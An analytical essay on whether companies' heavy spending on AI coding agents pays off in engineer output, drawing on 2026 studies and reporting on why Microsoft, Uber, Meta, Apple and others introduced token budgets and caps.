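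Suppose an engineer costs $16,000 a month and merges four pull requests with $50 of AI. With $500 of AI, the engineer merges eight.

| | With $50 of AI | With $500 of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per month | 4 | 8 |
| AI cost per pull request | $12.50 | $62.50 |
| Pay per pull request | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Total cost per pull request | $4,012.50 | $2,062.50 |

The four extra pull requests cost $450 in AI, or about $112 each, compared with about $4,000 in pay for each of the original four. The AI cost per pull request rose fivefold, but the total cost per pull request, including pay, nearly halved. Even if the AI bill had risen twentyfold, to $1,000, each extra pull request would have cost $238 in AI.

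The same tenfold increase can lose money when the starting bill is higher. If the engineer's AI bill rises from $2,800 to $28,000 a month and output again doubles, the company pays $25,200 more for extra output worth $16,000. Whether the spending pays off therefore depends on the size of the bill and the value of the output, not just on a ratio such as "ten times the cost for twice the output."

The example relies on two doubtful assumptions: that the extra AI use caused the extra pull requests, and that these were worth as much as the original four.

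### Whether the AI caused the extra output

Heavy users may simply be better or busier programmers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that early adopters of AI tools at one software company were already far more productive than their colleagues before they adopted the tools. But *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) found that at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, engineers with no recorded use of coding agents had earlier made slightly more commits (saved sets of code changes) than the users had.

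If the engineer in the example would have merged seven pull requests without the extra AI, the $450 bought only one more. The $450 is still only about a ninth of the $4,000 in pay. Spending at this level would therefore be worth the money unless selection explained almost the whole difference in output.

*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) compares the same engineers' output in different weeks, which removes lasting differences between people. It covers 16,223 engineers in Microsoft's Cloud and AI division over 43 weeks of 2025 and adjusts for the hours they spent coding. Compared with weeks without Copilot, engineers completed 21% more pull requests in weeks of light use, 39% more in weeks of moderate use and 41% more in weeks of heavy use, so the average gain was almost as large at moderate use as at heavy use. However, these engineers mostly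 used Copilot inside their code editors, and the data leave out the command-line agent that Microsoft's engineers now use.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examines the use of that agent and Claude Code at Microsoft from January to April 2026. Engineers who adopted either one merged about 24% more pull requests than the researchers predicted from the output of colleagues who used neither. Compared with weeks when they used no agent, the same engineers' output was 15% higher in weeks with three days of use and 50% higher in weeks with five or more.

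The comparison by days of use suggests that returns rise with use, while Heilman and colleagues found that they flatten. Working time may explain part of the difference. An engineer who takes two days off is less likely to use an agent on five days and also has less time to finish pull requests, and the comparison doesn't adjust for hours worked. It also counts days rather than dollars, so a contributor who spent $300 and one who spent $28,000 could both have used an agent every working day. The results therefore support regular use but don't show how much to spend on it. The researchers in both studies work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

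Agarwal and colleagues measured the token use of 404 JetBrains engineers over five weeks. They found that engineers made about 10% more commits in weeks when they used twice their usual number of tokens, with a plausible range of 2% to 25%. A tenfold increase would correspond to about 35% more commits. JetBrains had set no spending target, so its engineers had less reason than those at some companies to use extra tokens for show.

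This relationship gives a rough estimate of the marginal return. If *V* is the value of an engineer's monthly output, *s* is monthly AI spending and *e* is the percentage rise in output that goes with a 1% rise in spending, then

value of the next dollar of AI = *e* × *V* / *s*

In the JetBrains data, *e* is about 0.13. For an engineer whose output is worth $16,000 a month and who spends $300 a month on AI, the next dollar of spending would add about $7 of output. At $2,080 a month, the next dollar would add only $1, and spending beyond that would lose money. The plausible range for *e*, from 0.03 to 0.32, puts this break-even point between $480 and $5,120 a month.

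The median Microsoft contributor spent less than the lowest of these limits, and the five-figure entries are far above the highest. Even if the engineer's output were worth $25,000 a month, the highest limit would be only $8,000. But engineers chose how much AI to use, and a busy week may raise both token use and commits, in which case the effect of AI is smaller than estimated. The effect could also be larger, because commits don't count all useful work. In an anonymous JetBrains survey, technical staff reported using coding agents for research, planning or other tasks besides coding in 89% of their evaluations.

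By the same formula, the best level of AI spending is the fraction *e* of the value of output. Huang's advice to spend half of an engineer's pay on tokens would require *e* to be 0.5, or the engineer's output to be worth about four times the pay. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) gives his rule more support, calling it "not far off" based on simulations of software teams, but the best teams often spent less than half when agents were weak or bugs were expensive. The teams with the weakest agents had the highest ratios of AI costs to developer costs and were cheaper than people alone in less than half of the scenarios, so a high ratio can mean that the agents are poor value.

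Engineers at OpenAI occasionally produce several times their normal output. Epoch AI asked AI models to estimate how long the work of 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have taken without AI. By those estimates, about 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026 included work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. The estimates are an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

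### The newest comparisons

In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial, which tests cause better than any comparison of people who chose how much AI to use. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes it as a study of sixteen experienced developers working on their own projects. They took 19% longer with AI, but they used tools from early 2025, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

A more recent test came when a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable public model, for 19 days starting June 12, 2026. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) compared 297 Fable users with 8,908 developers who had used Claude Opus 4.8 throughout. Most of the Fable users switched to Opus, which scored 11 points lower on a standard coding benchmark. The share of their pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher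 when Fable was available, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a better model had little room to raise the share of pull requests that were merged. More than 90% of these developers' pull requests were merged anyway, and in a sample that Hua examined, authors had merged 95% of them themselves. Developers opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards, so there was no obvious loss of output either, but the count doesn't measure changes in difficulty or quality. The test also compares two strong models rather than AI with no AI, so it gives no reason to doubt coding agents in general. It gives some reason to doubt that paying for the best model always brings more finished work.

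He and colleagues followed 802 developers as their company tried to double its output with AI. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while monthly pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold, to 44. If the spending caused the whole increase, each extra pull request cost about $45. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the April level of use, which works out at about $61 per added pull request.

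The size of that effect is uncertain, with estimates of the average gain across all months after adoption ranging from about 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method. The lowest estimates could be due to chance, though the researchers think they attribute too much of the rise to general trends. The company was also a favourable setting, with no limits on token use and many new projects. In its older code, the gain was only about 12% and was not clearly different from zero.

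### From pull requests to finished software

The amount of work in a pull request varies. Developers at the company He and colleagues studied opened 44 a month, whereas the heaviest users in Jellyfish's data merged about nine. Developers could also raise their count by splitting one change into several. That doesn't seem to have happened at this company, where the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, but longer code isn't necessarily more useful.

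Someone also has to review the extra work. At the same company, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but that measure misses many faults. *Vibe Coding* cites more worrying data from Faros, another company that measures engineers' work. Across 22,000 developers, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output.

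*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, measures how much of the gain remains at the end of the process. It uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, matching each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who was similarly active a year earlier and comparing their output over the following months. The table gives the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for tools that suggest code as a person types and for agents that work alongside the developer.

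| Weekly output | Gain with code suggestions | Gain with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Releases of finished software | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to bottlenecks. AI writes code quickly, but people still have to review it, combine it with other work and decide when to release it. The researchers estimate that AI's output and human effort are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and zero means that it can't at all.

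A simplified version with one stage, in which code and human work count equally, shows how much this matters:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponents follow from the 0.25. If both inputs start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling the code then raises output by 21%, but no amount of code can raise it by more than 26% unless people do more too, so further code soon adds almost nothing.

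The study covers only public code and people who adopted agents in 2025, before the current models. Commits rose 217% for the least active quarter of developers and 62% for the most active, so full-time engineers probably gain less than the table suggests. A count of releases may understate progress if each release contains more new features. But people who adopted a paid GitHub plan without AI showed no lasting rise in commits, which makes it less likely that the agent adopters were simply entering a busy period.

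Even with these losses, the extra spending would still be worthwhile for the engineer in the example who went from $50 to $500 of AI. In percentage terms, releases rose roughly a third as much as pull requests. If doubling the engineer's pull requests produced only a third more finished software, the gain would be worth about $5,300 a month. The extra AI would cost $450, and a colleague on the same pay might spend four hours, or $400, reviewing the four extra pull requests. But the same gain would cover less than a fifth of a $28,000 monthly AI bill.

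### AI use and rewards at Microsoft

Business Insider's analysis of the spreadsheet found no meaningful link between employees' AI use and their bonus rating, raise or chance of promotion. The Next Web concludes that Microsoft employees are paid more for working on AI, but not for using it heavily. Business Insider's finding is only weak evidence that heavy users produce no more than their colleagues.

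Rewards depend on more than output, because managers also judge the quality and importance of someone's work, often relative to colleagues. If AI made a whole team twice as productive, its members' relative ratings might not change. Raises are an especially imprecise measure of output because they ranged only from 0% to 3.5%. On a $200,000 salary, the largest and smallest raises would differ by $7,000. Bonuses vary much more, so the lack of a link between AI spending and bonuses is somewhat more informative. But bonuses also rise steeply with seniority, so an analysis that doesn't compare people at the same level could easily miss a link or find a false one.

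The AI column and the reviews also cover different periods, 28 days and a year respectively. Copilot's command-line agent became generally available only in late February 2026. An engineer who began using agents heavily in July would have a large entry in the AI column but a review based mostly on earlier work.

The small sample adds to the problem. Suppose AI use over the whole year had a correlation of 0.2 with raises, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If one month's use had a correlation of 0.5 with the whole year's use, the expected correlation in the spreadsheet would be 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Even with a random sample of 350 people, an analyst would fail to distinguish that from chance about half the time.

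If Microsoft rewards output at all, the lack of a link between AI spending and bonuses is slight evidence against AI having a very strong effect on individual output. It is just as much evidence against the idea that Microsoft's heavy users are simply its best engineers, who should have earned larger bonuses whether or not AI helped them.

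## Why companies limited employees' AI spending

In the spring of 2026, several large American companies ranked employees by how much AI they used. By midsummer, many of them were limiting that use. Microsoft did so before the spreadsheet became public, and 404 Media described it as one of the last major companies to set limits.

### From rankings to limits

*微软叫停Tokenmaxxing！预算卡死，超限自负* (听雨, 2026) dates the trend to March, when employees at Meta, OpenAI and other companies were competing on internal rankings of token use. A Meta employee built a ranking called "Claudeonomics", which listed the 250 heaviest users among about 85,000 employees and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes Meta employees who had agents do research for hours just to use up tokens. By mid-April, Gergely was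 reporting the same habit at Microsoft and Salesforce.

Uber ranked its teams by their use of AI tools. In April, its technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that the company had already spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools. By most accounts this took four months, though Gergely says it took three.

In its first cut, on May 14, Microsoft told engineers in Experiences and Devices, the division behind Windows and Microsoft 365, to stop using Claude Code by June 30, according to the Miami Herald. The company had opened the tool to thousands of employees only the previous December. At the end of May, Amazon closed KiroRank, which ranked employees by their use of Amazon's AI coding tool.

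On June 2, Bloomberg reported that Uber was limiting employees to $1,500 a month on each AI coding tool. Lung (2026), in *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget*, writes that Uber had introduced the limits "in recent months". By June 17, AT&T, Meta and Walmart were limiting their employees too, according to Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*. That month the consulting firm Accenture told staff to use less AI for basic tasks.

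Microsoft's divisions have had token budgets since July. The public learned of them in early August, when 404 Media reported on a memo from Jay Parikh, the executive vice president who runs CoreAI. 听雨's account of the memo appeared on August 5. The first reports of the spreadsheet came around August 26.

### Whether the $28,000 bill prompted Microsoft's limits

Several outlets instead suggested that one employee's spending led to Microsoft's limits. Edison states in *One Microsoft Employee Spent $28,000 on AI in 28 Days* that the bill prompted Microsoft's token budgets and its switch to a cheaper model. TechRadar's headline says Microsoft cracked down "after" the employee spent the money. The headline of *28 000 dollars d'IA en 28 jours* (Bada, 2026) presents the employee as the last straw, and 凤凰网's *消息称微软收紧AI成本，有员工28天挥霍2.8万美元Token* (2026) repeats a claim that the bill alarmed senior management.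 Landymore writes that the timing is "perhaps no coincidence", although the same article dates Parikh's memo to early August.

The limits were already in force when news of the spreadsheet came out, so the news can't have caused them. Microsoft could have found the $28,000 bill in its own records before any journalist did, which is harder to rule out because the published accounts don't give the dates of the 28 days. If the employee copied the figure in August, those 28 days began in July at the earliest, when the divisions already had their budgets. The employee may have had similar bills in the spring, but none of these outlets cites a Microsoft document or official linking the limits to one person.

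The limits also don't look like a response to one person's spending. Microsoft's fiscal year begins on July 1, so the token budgets probably came out of its yearly planning, which would have started months earlier. The internal guidelines that accompanied the memo mention many engineers who spend between hundreds and a few thousand dollars a month, far less than $28,000. And Microsoft could have told one extravagant employee to stop without changing the default model for everyone else.

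Microsoft's leaders were also questioning token spending before July. In early June, Parikh told Semafor that "just generating a lot of code doesn't do anything" (*Why companies are penny pinching on tokens*). On a podcast the same month, chief executive Satya Nadella said there was "a lot" of tokenmaxxing at Microsoft. In *Optimizing the frontier*, published on Microsoft's AI site on July 29, Suleyman (2026) called token efficiency the industry's next big focus.

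### Caps, budgets and cheaper defaults

These measures, which news reports often call "caps", affect employees very differently. Uber has a hard cap, a fixed limit on each person's spending on each tool, but employees can ask permission to exceed it.

Microsoft's token budgets apply to divisions. The Next Web's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets* describes them as spending caps, but the guidelines call them targets. Microsoft hasn't published the amounts, and the guidelines set no spending targets for individual engineers. Открытые системы's *Microsoft ограничивает использование ИИ-инструментов сотрудниками* (2026) reports that the company will raise or lower each division's budget according to its needs. An engineer might therefore notice no limit unless the division overspends, and might then have to stop in the middle of a project.

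Microsoft also made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 the default model for internal use because it was cheaper. People can override a default, but many won't. Huang and colleagues describe a travel technology company that similarly changed its default from Claude Opus to the cheaper Sonnet but kept Opus available.

Other companies restricted specific tools or models. AT&T limited some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, and Citi temporarily suspended some expensive models. An American aerospace manufacturer in Huang and colleagues' report switched off Claude Opus 4.8 and its faster, more expensive version. Cost isn't always the reason for such restrictions. Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI tokenmaxxing is costly* reports that Microsoft was limiting use of Claude Fable 5 because of Anthropic's rules on keeping customers' data.

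The mildest measure is a dashboard that shows employees their own spending, which Uber and Microsoft provide. The Next Web notes that Microsoft would need the agreement of the works council in Germany, the elected body that represents staff, because the dashboard could be used to monitor them.

Most of the more than 50 companies that Huang and colleagues spoke to had hard caps, but the amounts varied widely. The aerospace manufacturer allowed $250 a month, a large drug company $500, and the software firms Workday and Stripe about $2,000. Some firms alert a manager when someone overspends instead of cutting the person off. One cybersecurity company sets guidelines of $800 a month for junior staff and $1,600 to $4,000 for senior staff. Data scientists get the most because their large datasets use many tokens. A large airline makes each project pay for its tokens out of the revenue it expects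 to bring in.

### A $1,500 cap on Microsoft's figures

At least half of the contributors in each Microsoft division would not reach Uber's monthly cap, which is equivalent to about $1,380 over 28 days. Median spending is below that in every division, including CoreAI, where it is $975.

The largest entries would be far smaller. The table shows the reduction if each employee had used only one tool, or had split the spending evenly between two.

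| Entry over 28 days | Reduction with one tool | Reduction with two tools |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000, Security | 86% | 72% |
| $15,000, Cloud and AI | 91% | 82% |
| $16,000, CoreAI | 91% | 83% |
| $28,000, Customer and Partner Solutions | 95% | 90% |

With one tool each, the four employees would have spent a total of about $5,500 instead of $69,000. The difference of more than $63,000 equals the spending of 210 contributors at the median. A cap therefore appeals to finance departments because it can save a lot of money without affecting most people.

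A lower cap, such as the aerospace manufacturer's $250, would restrict more than half of the contributors, because the median contributor spends $326 in a calendar month. When that company introduced its limit, some of its heaviest users reached it in four days.

### Why companies limit a cost that is small beside pay

The typical Microsoft contributor's AI use costs at most a few percent of base salary, so a small gain in output would pay for it. But that ratio only describes spending at one point in time, and finance departments have to plan for the year ahead.

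Raises are usually small, so a manager can predict next year's payroll fairly well from this year's if staff numbers stay the same. AI spending has been much harder to predict. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that the average business on its platform spent 13 times as much on tokens in January 2026 as a year earlier. The biggest spenders' AI costs jumped by at least half in about one month out of four.

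Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* that clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. Wang gave the example of a company whose 20,000 developers each use $200 of AI a month. That is $4 million a month, or 1.2% of pay if the developers earn $200,000 a year. At that pace of doubling, the company would be paying $32 million a month after six months. After a year, it would be paying $12,800 a month per developer, or 77% of salary. Few bills keep doubling for that long, but the company has to set its budget without knowing when the growth will stop.

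Uber's budget failed in this way. Willison (2026) points out that Uber would have set it in 2025, before anyone could have known how popular coding agents would become. A company that spends a year's budget in four months is spending three times as fast as planned. Higher prices may have threatened to increase the overrun, because 听雨 reports that Cursor's latest offer to Uber was four to five times the previous one. An overrun shows only that the forecast was wrong, not whether the spending was too high or the budget too low.

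Metered billing makes these surprises more likely than flat fees did, because every extra agent session adds to the bill. GitHub switched Copilot to metered billing on June 1, and AT&T was limiting some employees' Copilot access by June 17. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the new billing was one reason for AT&T's limits.

A few people can also account for most of the spending. Huang and colleagues report that Meta's employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that the heaviest user used about 280 billion, roughly 400 times the average for the company's 85,000 employees. The travel technology company, which has 1,500 employees, spends a little under $10 million a year on AI. Most of its staff have a default budget of $200 a month. If all 1,500 spent that much, the total would be $3.6 million a year. Assuming the present limits applied all year, the remaining $6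 million or so must come from people with larger budgets.

At Meta, AI spending may not have been small compared with pay. Huang and colleagues estimate that the company was spending at least about $50,000 per employee per year at list prices. But the estimate is based on 70 trillion tokens a month, which would cost about $11,000 per employee per year at the $1.15 per million tokens that Ramp's customers were paying in March. Either amount could justify scrutiny from the finance department, especially when a ranking encouraged employees to spend more.

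### Rankings that rewarded waste

Ranking employees by token use rewards spending, whatever the result. An engineer who solves a problem with one short request ranks below a colleague who has an agent try for six hours and fail. One engineer told Gergely that they had asked AI to build features they never intended to use and to answer questions already covered in the company's documentation. The AI took ten times as long as looking up the answer, but using it raised the engineer's token count. The engineer was fairly new to the company and worried about seeming to use too little AI.

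Fear of a bad review made this worse at some companies. According to 听雨, Shopify and Meta counted AI use in performance reviews, so employees could benefit from wasting tokens. At Amazon, staff gave agents unnecessary tasks to climb the KiroRank ranking. When it closed, senior vice president Dave Treadwell asked employees not to use AI for the sake of it. Meta now assesses what employees achieve with AI instead of how many tokens they use. Employees can exaggerate their achievements too, but they no longer gain by running agents needlessly.

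Huang and colleagues blame the overruns at Uber and Meta on poor incentives and lax oversight, and say they found nothing similar at the other companies they spoke to. If they are right, Meta and Amazon could have removed much of the waste by closing their rankings. A cap also stops waste above its limit, but it stops useful work too. The companies that spoke to SemiAnalysis may have been reluctant to admit waste, so it could be more common than the report suggests.

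Companies are more willing to cut AI spending when they don't know what it achieves. *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026) quotes a May interview with Uber's operating chief, Andrew Macdonald. Asked about the link between the company's growing use of Claude Code and new features for customers, he said, "That link is not there yet." He allowed that more might be getting finished, but he couldn't connect the statistics on AI use to, say, 25% more useful features.

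Macdonald was describing a gap in what Uber could measure, not a finding that the tools didn't work. The studies of pull requests and releases show that output from AI is hard to measure even for researchers with good data. But a manager who has overspent a budget needs to justify asking for more, and being unable to tell whether the tools helped is not a good justification.

### Stated and unstated reasons

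Parikh's memo presented Microsoft's limits as a way to get better value. "We are optimizing for more impact per token," he wrote in a passage Moore quoted, adding that Microsoft was not trying to use fewer tokens. 404 Media got the memo from an anonymous employee. Microsoft declined to comment when ITPro asked whether the report was true, according to its article *Microsoft has joined the growing list of companies cracking down on ‘tokenmaxxing’*.

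Microsoft's reasons for cancelling the Claude Code licences are more disputed. Rajesh Jha, who headed Experiences and Devices, told staff that Copilot CLI was "a product we can help shape directly with GitHub" (Windows Central's *Microsoft cancels Claude Code licenses, shifting developers to GitHub Copilot CLI*). Unnamed sources told The Verge that money also mattered. They pointed to the June 30 deadline, the last day of Microsoft's fiscal year (The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses and pushes developers back*).

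Cancelling a licence on the last day of a year saves almost nothing in that year, so the deadline was more likely meant to save money in the new year than in the old one. It is unclear how much Microsoft would save, because its engineers can still choose Anthropic's models in Copilot CLI. If they use them as heavily as before, Microsoft may still owe Anthropic for the tokens.

Microsoft's switch to Copilot CLI kept Claude available, so saving money can't fully explain it. Microsoft sells Copilot CLI, but many of its own engineers preferred the rival tool. When thousands of them use Copilot CLI every day, they find its faults, and GitHub can fix them before customers complain. We think this was probably at least as important as the savings. Jha's memo gives much the same reason more politely, but it doesn't mention that it is embarrassing for a company when its staff prefer a competitor's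 product.

| Measure | Reason the company gave | Other likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Claude Code cancellations | A tool it can shape with GitHub | Savings, according to unnamed sources; support for its own product, inferred |
| Microsoft's token budgets and default model | More value per token | Fast-growing bills, inferred |
| Uber's cap | Responsible adoption and experimentation | An exhausted budget, according to Lung; doubtful returns, inferred from Macdonald |
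| Amazon's closure of KiroRank | Staff shouldn't use AI for its own sake | High bills, according to Landymore |
| AT&T's Copilot limits | Not published | High bills, according to Constantin; GitHub's new billing, inferred |

The software company Atlassian had a more obvious reason to limit spending, as its monthly AI bill had tripled in less than a year to more than $15 million, 听雨 reports. By the end of July, the company was giving staff "AI wallets", according to Human Resources Director's *Atlassian introduces new 'AI wallets' to employees* (2026).

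### Nadella's rule

In June, Nadella said on the podcast Hard Fork that the marginal cost of the productivity improvement must match the marginal cost of the token (The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella admits he's a token-maxer, too*). This rule for how much AI to use makes sense only if the first "cost" means the value of the improvement. Under that reading, an employee should keep using AI until another dollar of tokens brings only a dollar of useful output.

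The engineer in the earlier example, whose last $30,000 of AI returned 20 cents per dollar, would fail this test even though the spending as a whole paid off. Nadella therefore told people not to use "frontier models for non-frontier problems". Frontier models are the most capable and usually the most expensive. He didn't announce any limits at the time, but Microsoft's change of default model two months later follows the same reasoning.

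A uniform cap fits the rule badly because, under the rule, engineers who get different returns from AI should spend different amounts. Suppose two engineers each reach a cap of $1,500 a month. The first is doing a tedious migration of old code, which agents do well, and another $100 of tokens would bring $400 of output. The second is trying out ideas that mostly fail, and the last $100 brought only $20 of output. Moving $100 from the second engineer to the first would gain the company $380 of output at no extra cost.

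Divisional budgets are better in this respect because a manager can move money between people. That helps only if the manager knows who is using the money well, and managers who can't tell may give more to whoever asks most persistently.

Uber engineers who want to spend more than $1,500 have to request an exception and explain why, which gives the company some of the information it lacks about the value of further spending. But if an engineer and a manager who each cost $150 an hour spend 15 minutes on a request, it costs the company $75. That is reasonable when the engineer wants another $3,000, but not when the engineer wants another $100.

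### The case against limits

Neely (2026) argues in *Govern AI value, not the token allowance* that a flat allowance gives too little to people who have learned to use AI well and too much to those who haven't. The claim about giving too much is only partly convincing, since an unused allowance costs nothing under metered billing. The claim about giving too little is a serious objection. A cap restricts only the heaviest users, and if they also get the most out of AI, the company is cutting its most valuable AI spending.

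A handful of staff at SemiAnalysis itself spend thousands or tens of thousands of dollars a day on AI. The company sets no limits because, it says, its top performers are the ones using many tokens. As with the comparisons of pull requests, this doesn't show that using many tokens made them top performers.

Limits can also cost more than they save. If an engineer who costs $150 an hour spends half an hour a week working out how to save tokens, the company loses about $325 worth of work a month, as much as the median Microsoft contributor's AI bill.

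Some of the savings also merely shifted costs to Microsoft. Huang and colleagues found that some employees drafted their ideas in Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot, which didn't count towards their budgets, before using metered tokens on Claude or OpenAI's Codex. In November, Microsoft began limiting use of the chatbot by customers' employees who don't have a paid Copilot licence, according to *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses* (Millward, 2026). Microsoft didn't name this practice as the reason, and it may mainly have wanted to sell licences.

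The Microsoft employee who shared Parikh's memo called the budgets "the ultimate admission" that the company can't afford to let its staff use its AI products without limits. According to 听雨, an employee also asked what ordinary businesses should do if a company that runs its own AI infrastructure has to worry about the cost.

The complaint is awkward for Microsoft's sales staff, but it doesn't show that the products are poor value. When its data centres are busy, Microsoft has good reason to ration computing it could sell to customers. The limits are also fairly consistent with its message to customers, since Nadella was telling them in July to use Microsoft's cheaper models instead of costly frontier ones. However, the limits contradict the earlier encouragement to use as much AI as possible, which some employees had taken literally.

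### Limits in the autumn of 2026

Most of the changes reported since the summer have been new or tighter limits. Tilo (2026), in *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap*, reported in early November that Apple had reduced its allowance. Blake (2026), in *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers*, puts the limit for some engineers at $300 a day before October and $200 since. The lower limit allows $4,000 over 20 working days, almost three times Uber's cap on a single tool, but would still have cut the $28,000 bill at Microsoft by 86%.

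Accenture planned to centrally fund much less, $29 of Claude use per person per month, according to a memo leaked in October. Anything more would need approval and a project to pay for it. Some employees had been spending as much as $1,000. But Accenture denied setting a firm limit and said the $29 illustrated one part of its funding, according to Waterschoot (2026), in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*. If projects readily pay for the rest, heavy users may lose little except the time it takes to get approval. The arrangement also shows the consulting firm which client's work used the tokens.

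Salesforce encouraged its staff to use as many tokens as possible earlier in the year, but it now sets budgets by role. Business of GTM's *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (2026) reports that the budgets cover sales, customer success and services staff, and that a pilot team spent less than its budget. These jobs resemble those in Microsoft's Customer and Partner Solutions, where median spending is about $146 a month. A budget near the bottom of Salesforce's range would be enough for the typical contributor there, but the colleague with the $28,000 bill would need about 30 times the maximum.

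In August, Naga wrote that four times as many Uber employees were using frontier AI tools, but that costs had not risen as one might expect. He said this was "not because we've restricted access" and credited better caching, a different default model and showing engineers what they spend. Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, notes that Naga didn't say whether Uber was using more or less computing.

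If Uber's total bill fell while the number of users quadrupled, the average cost per user must have fallen by more than three-quarters. New users probably use AI less than the early enthusiasts, so the average could drop a long way without any engineer becoming more efficient. Naga's claim about access also seems inconsistent with the $1,500 cap, though most employees may never reach it. Rogelberg reports no change to the cap.

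AT&T saved money by automatically sending simpler requests to cheaper models. Blake reports that this cut the cost of its advanced AI tasks by up to 56%. Like a cheaper default model, this limits the cost of each request without stopping people from working, provided the cheaper model does the job properly the first time.

A few companies planned to loosen their limits. Huang and colleagues reported in June that the travel technology company expected to raise its budgets soon, and that the aerospace manufacturer had begun letting employees request more than $250. Falling prices also let employees buy more under any cap set in dollars. At the average prices Ramp's customers paid, Apple's $200 a day would have bought slightly more tokens in September than $300 did in March, so its engineers might have been able to do as much as in the spring despite the cut.

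Limits also hadn't stopped AI spending from growing at the firms that spend the most. Their spending per employee dipped briefly in August, then reached a new high in October. As of early December, there were no public reports that Microsoft had abandoned its divisional budgets or given individual engineers a hard cap. Some divisions may have received more money since July, but outsiders can't tell because the original amounts haven't been published.
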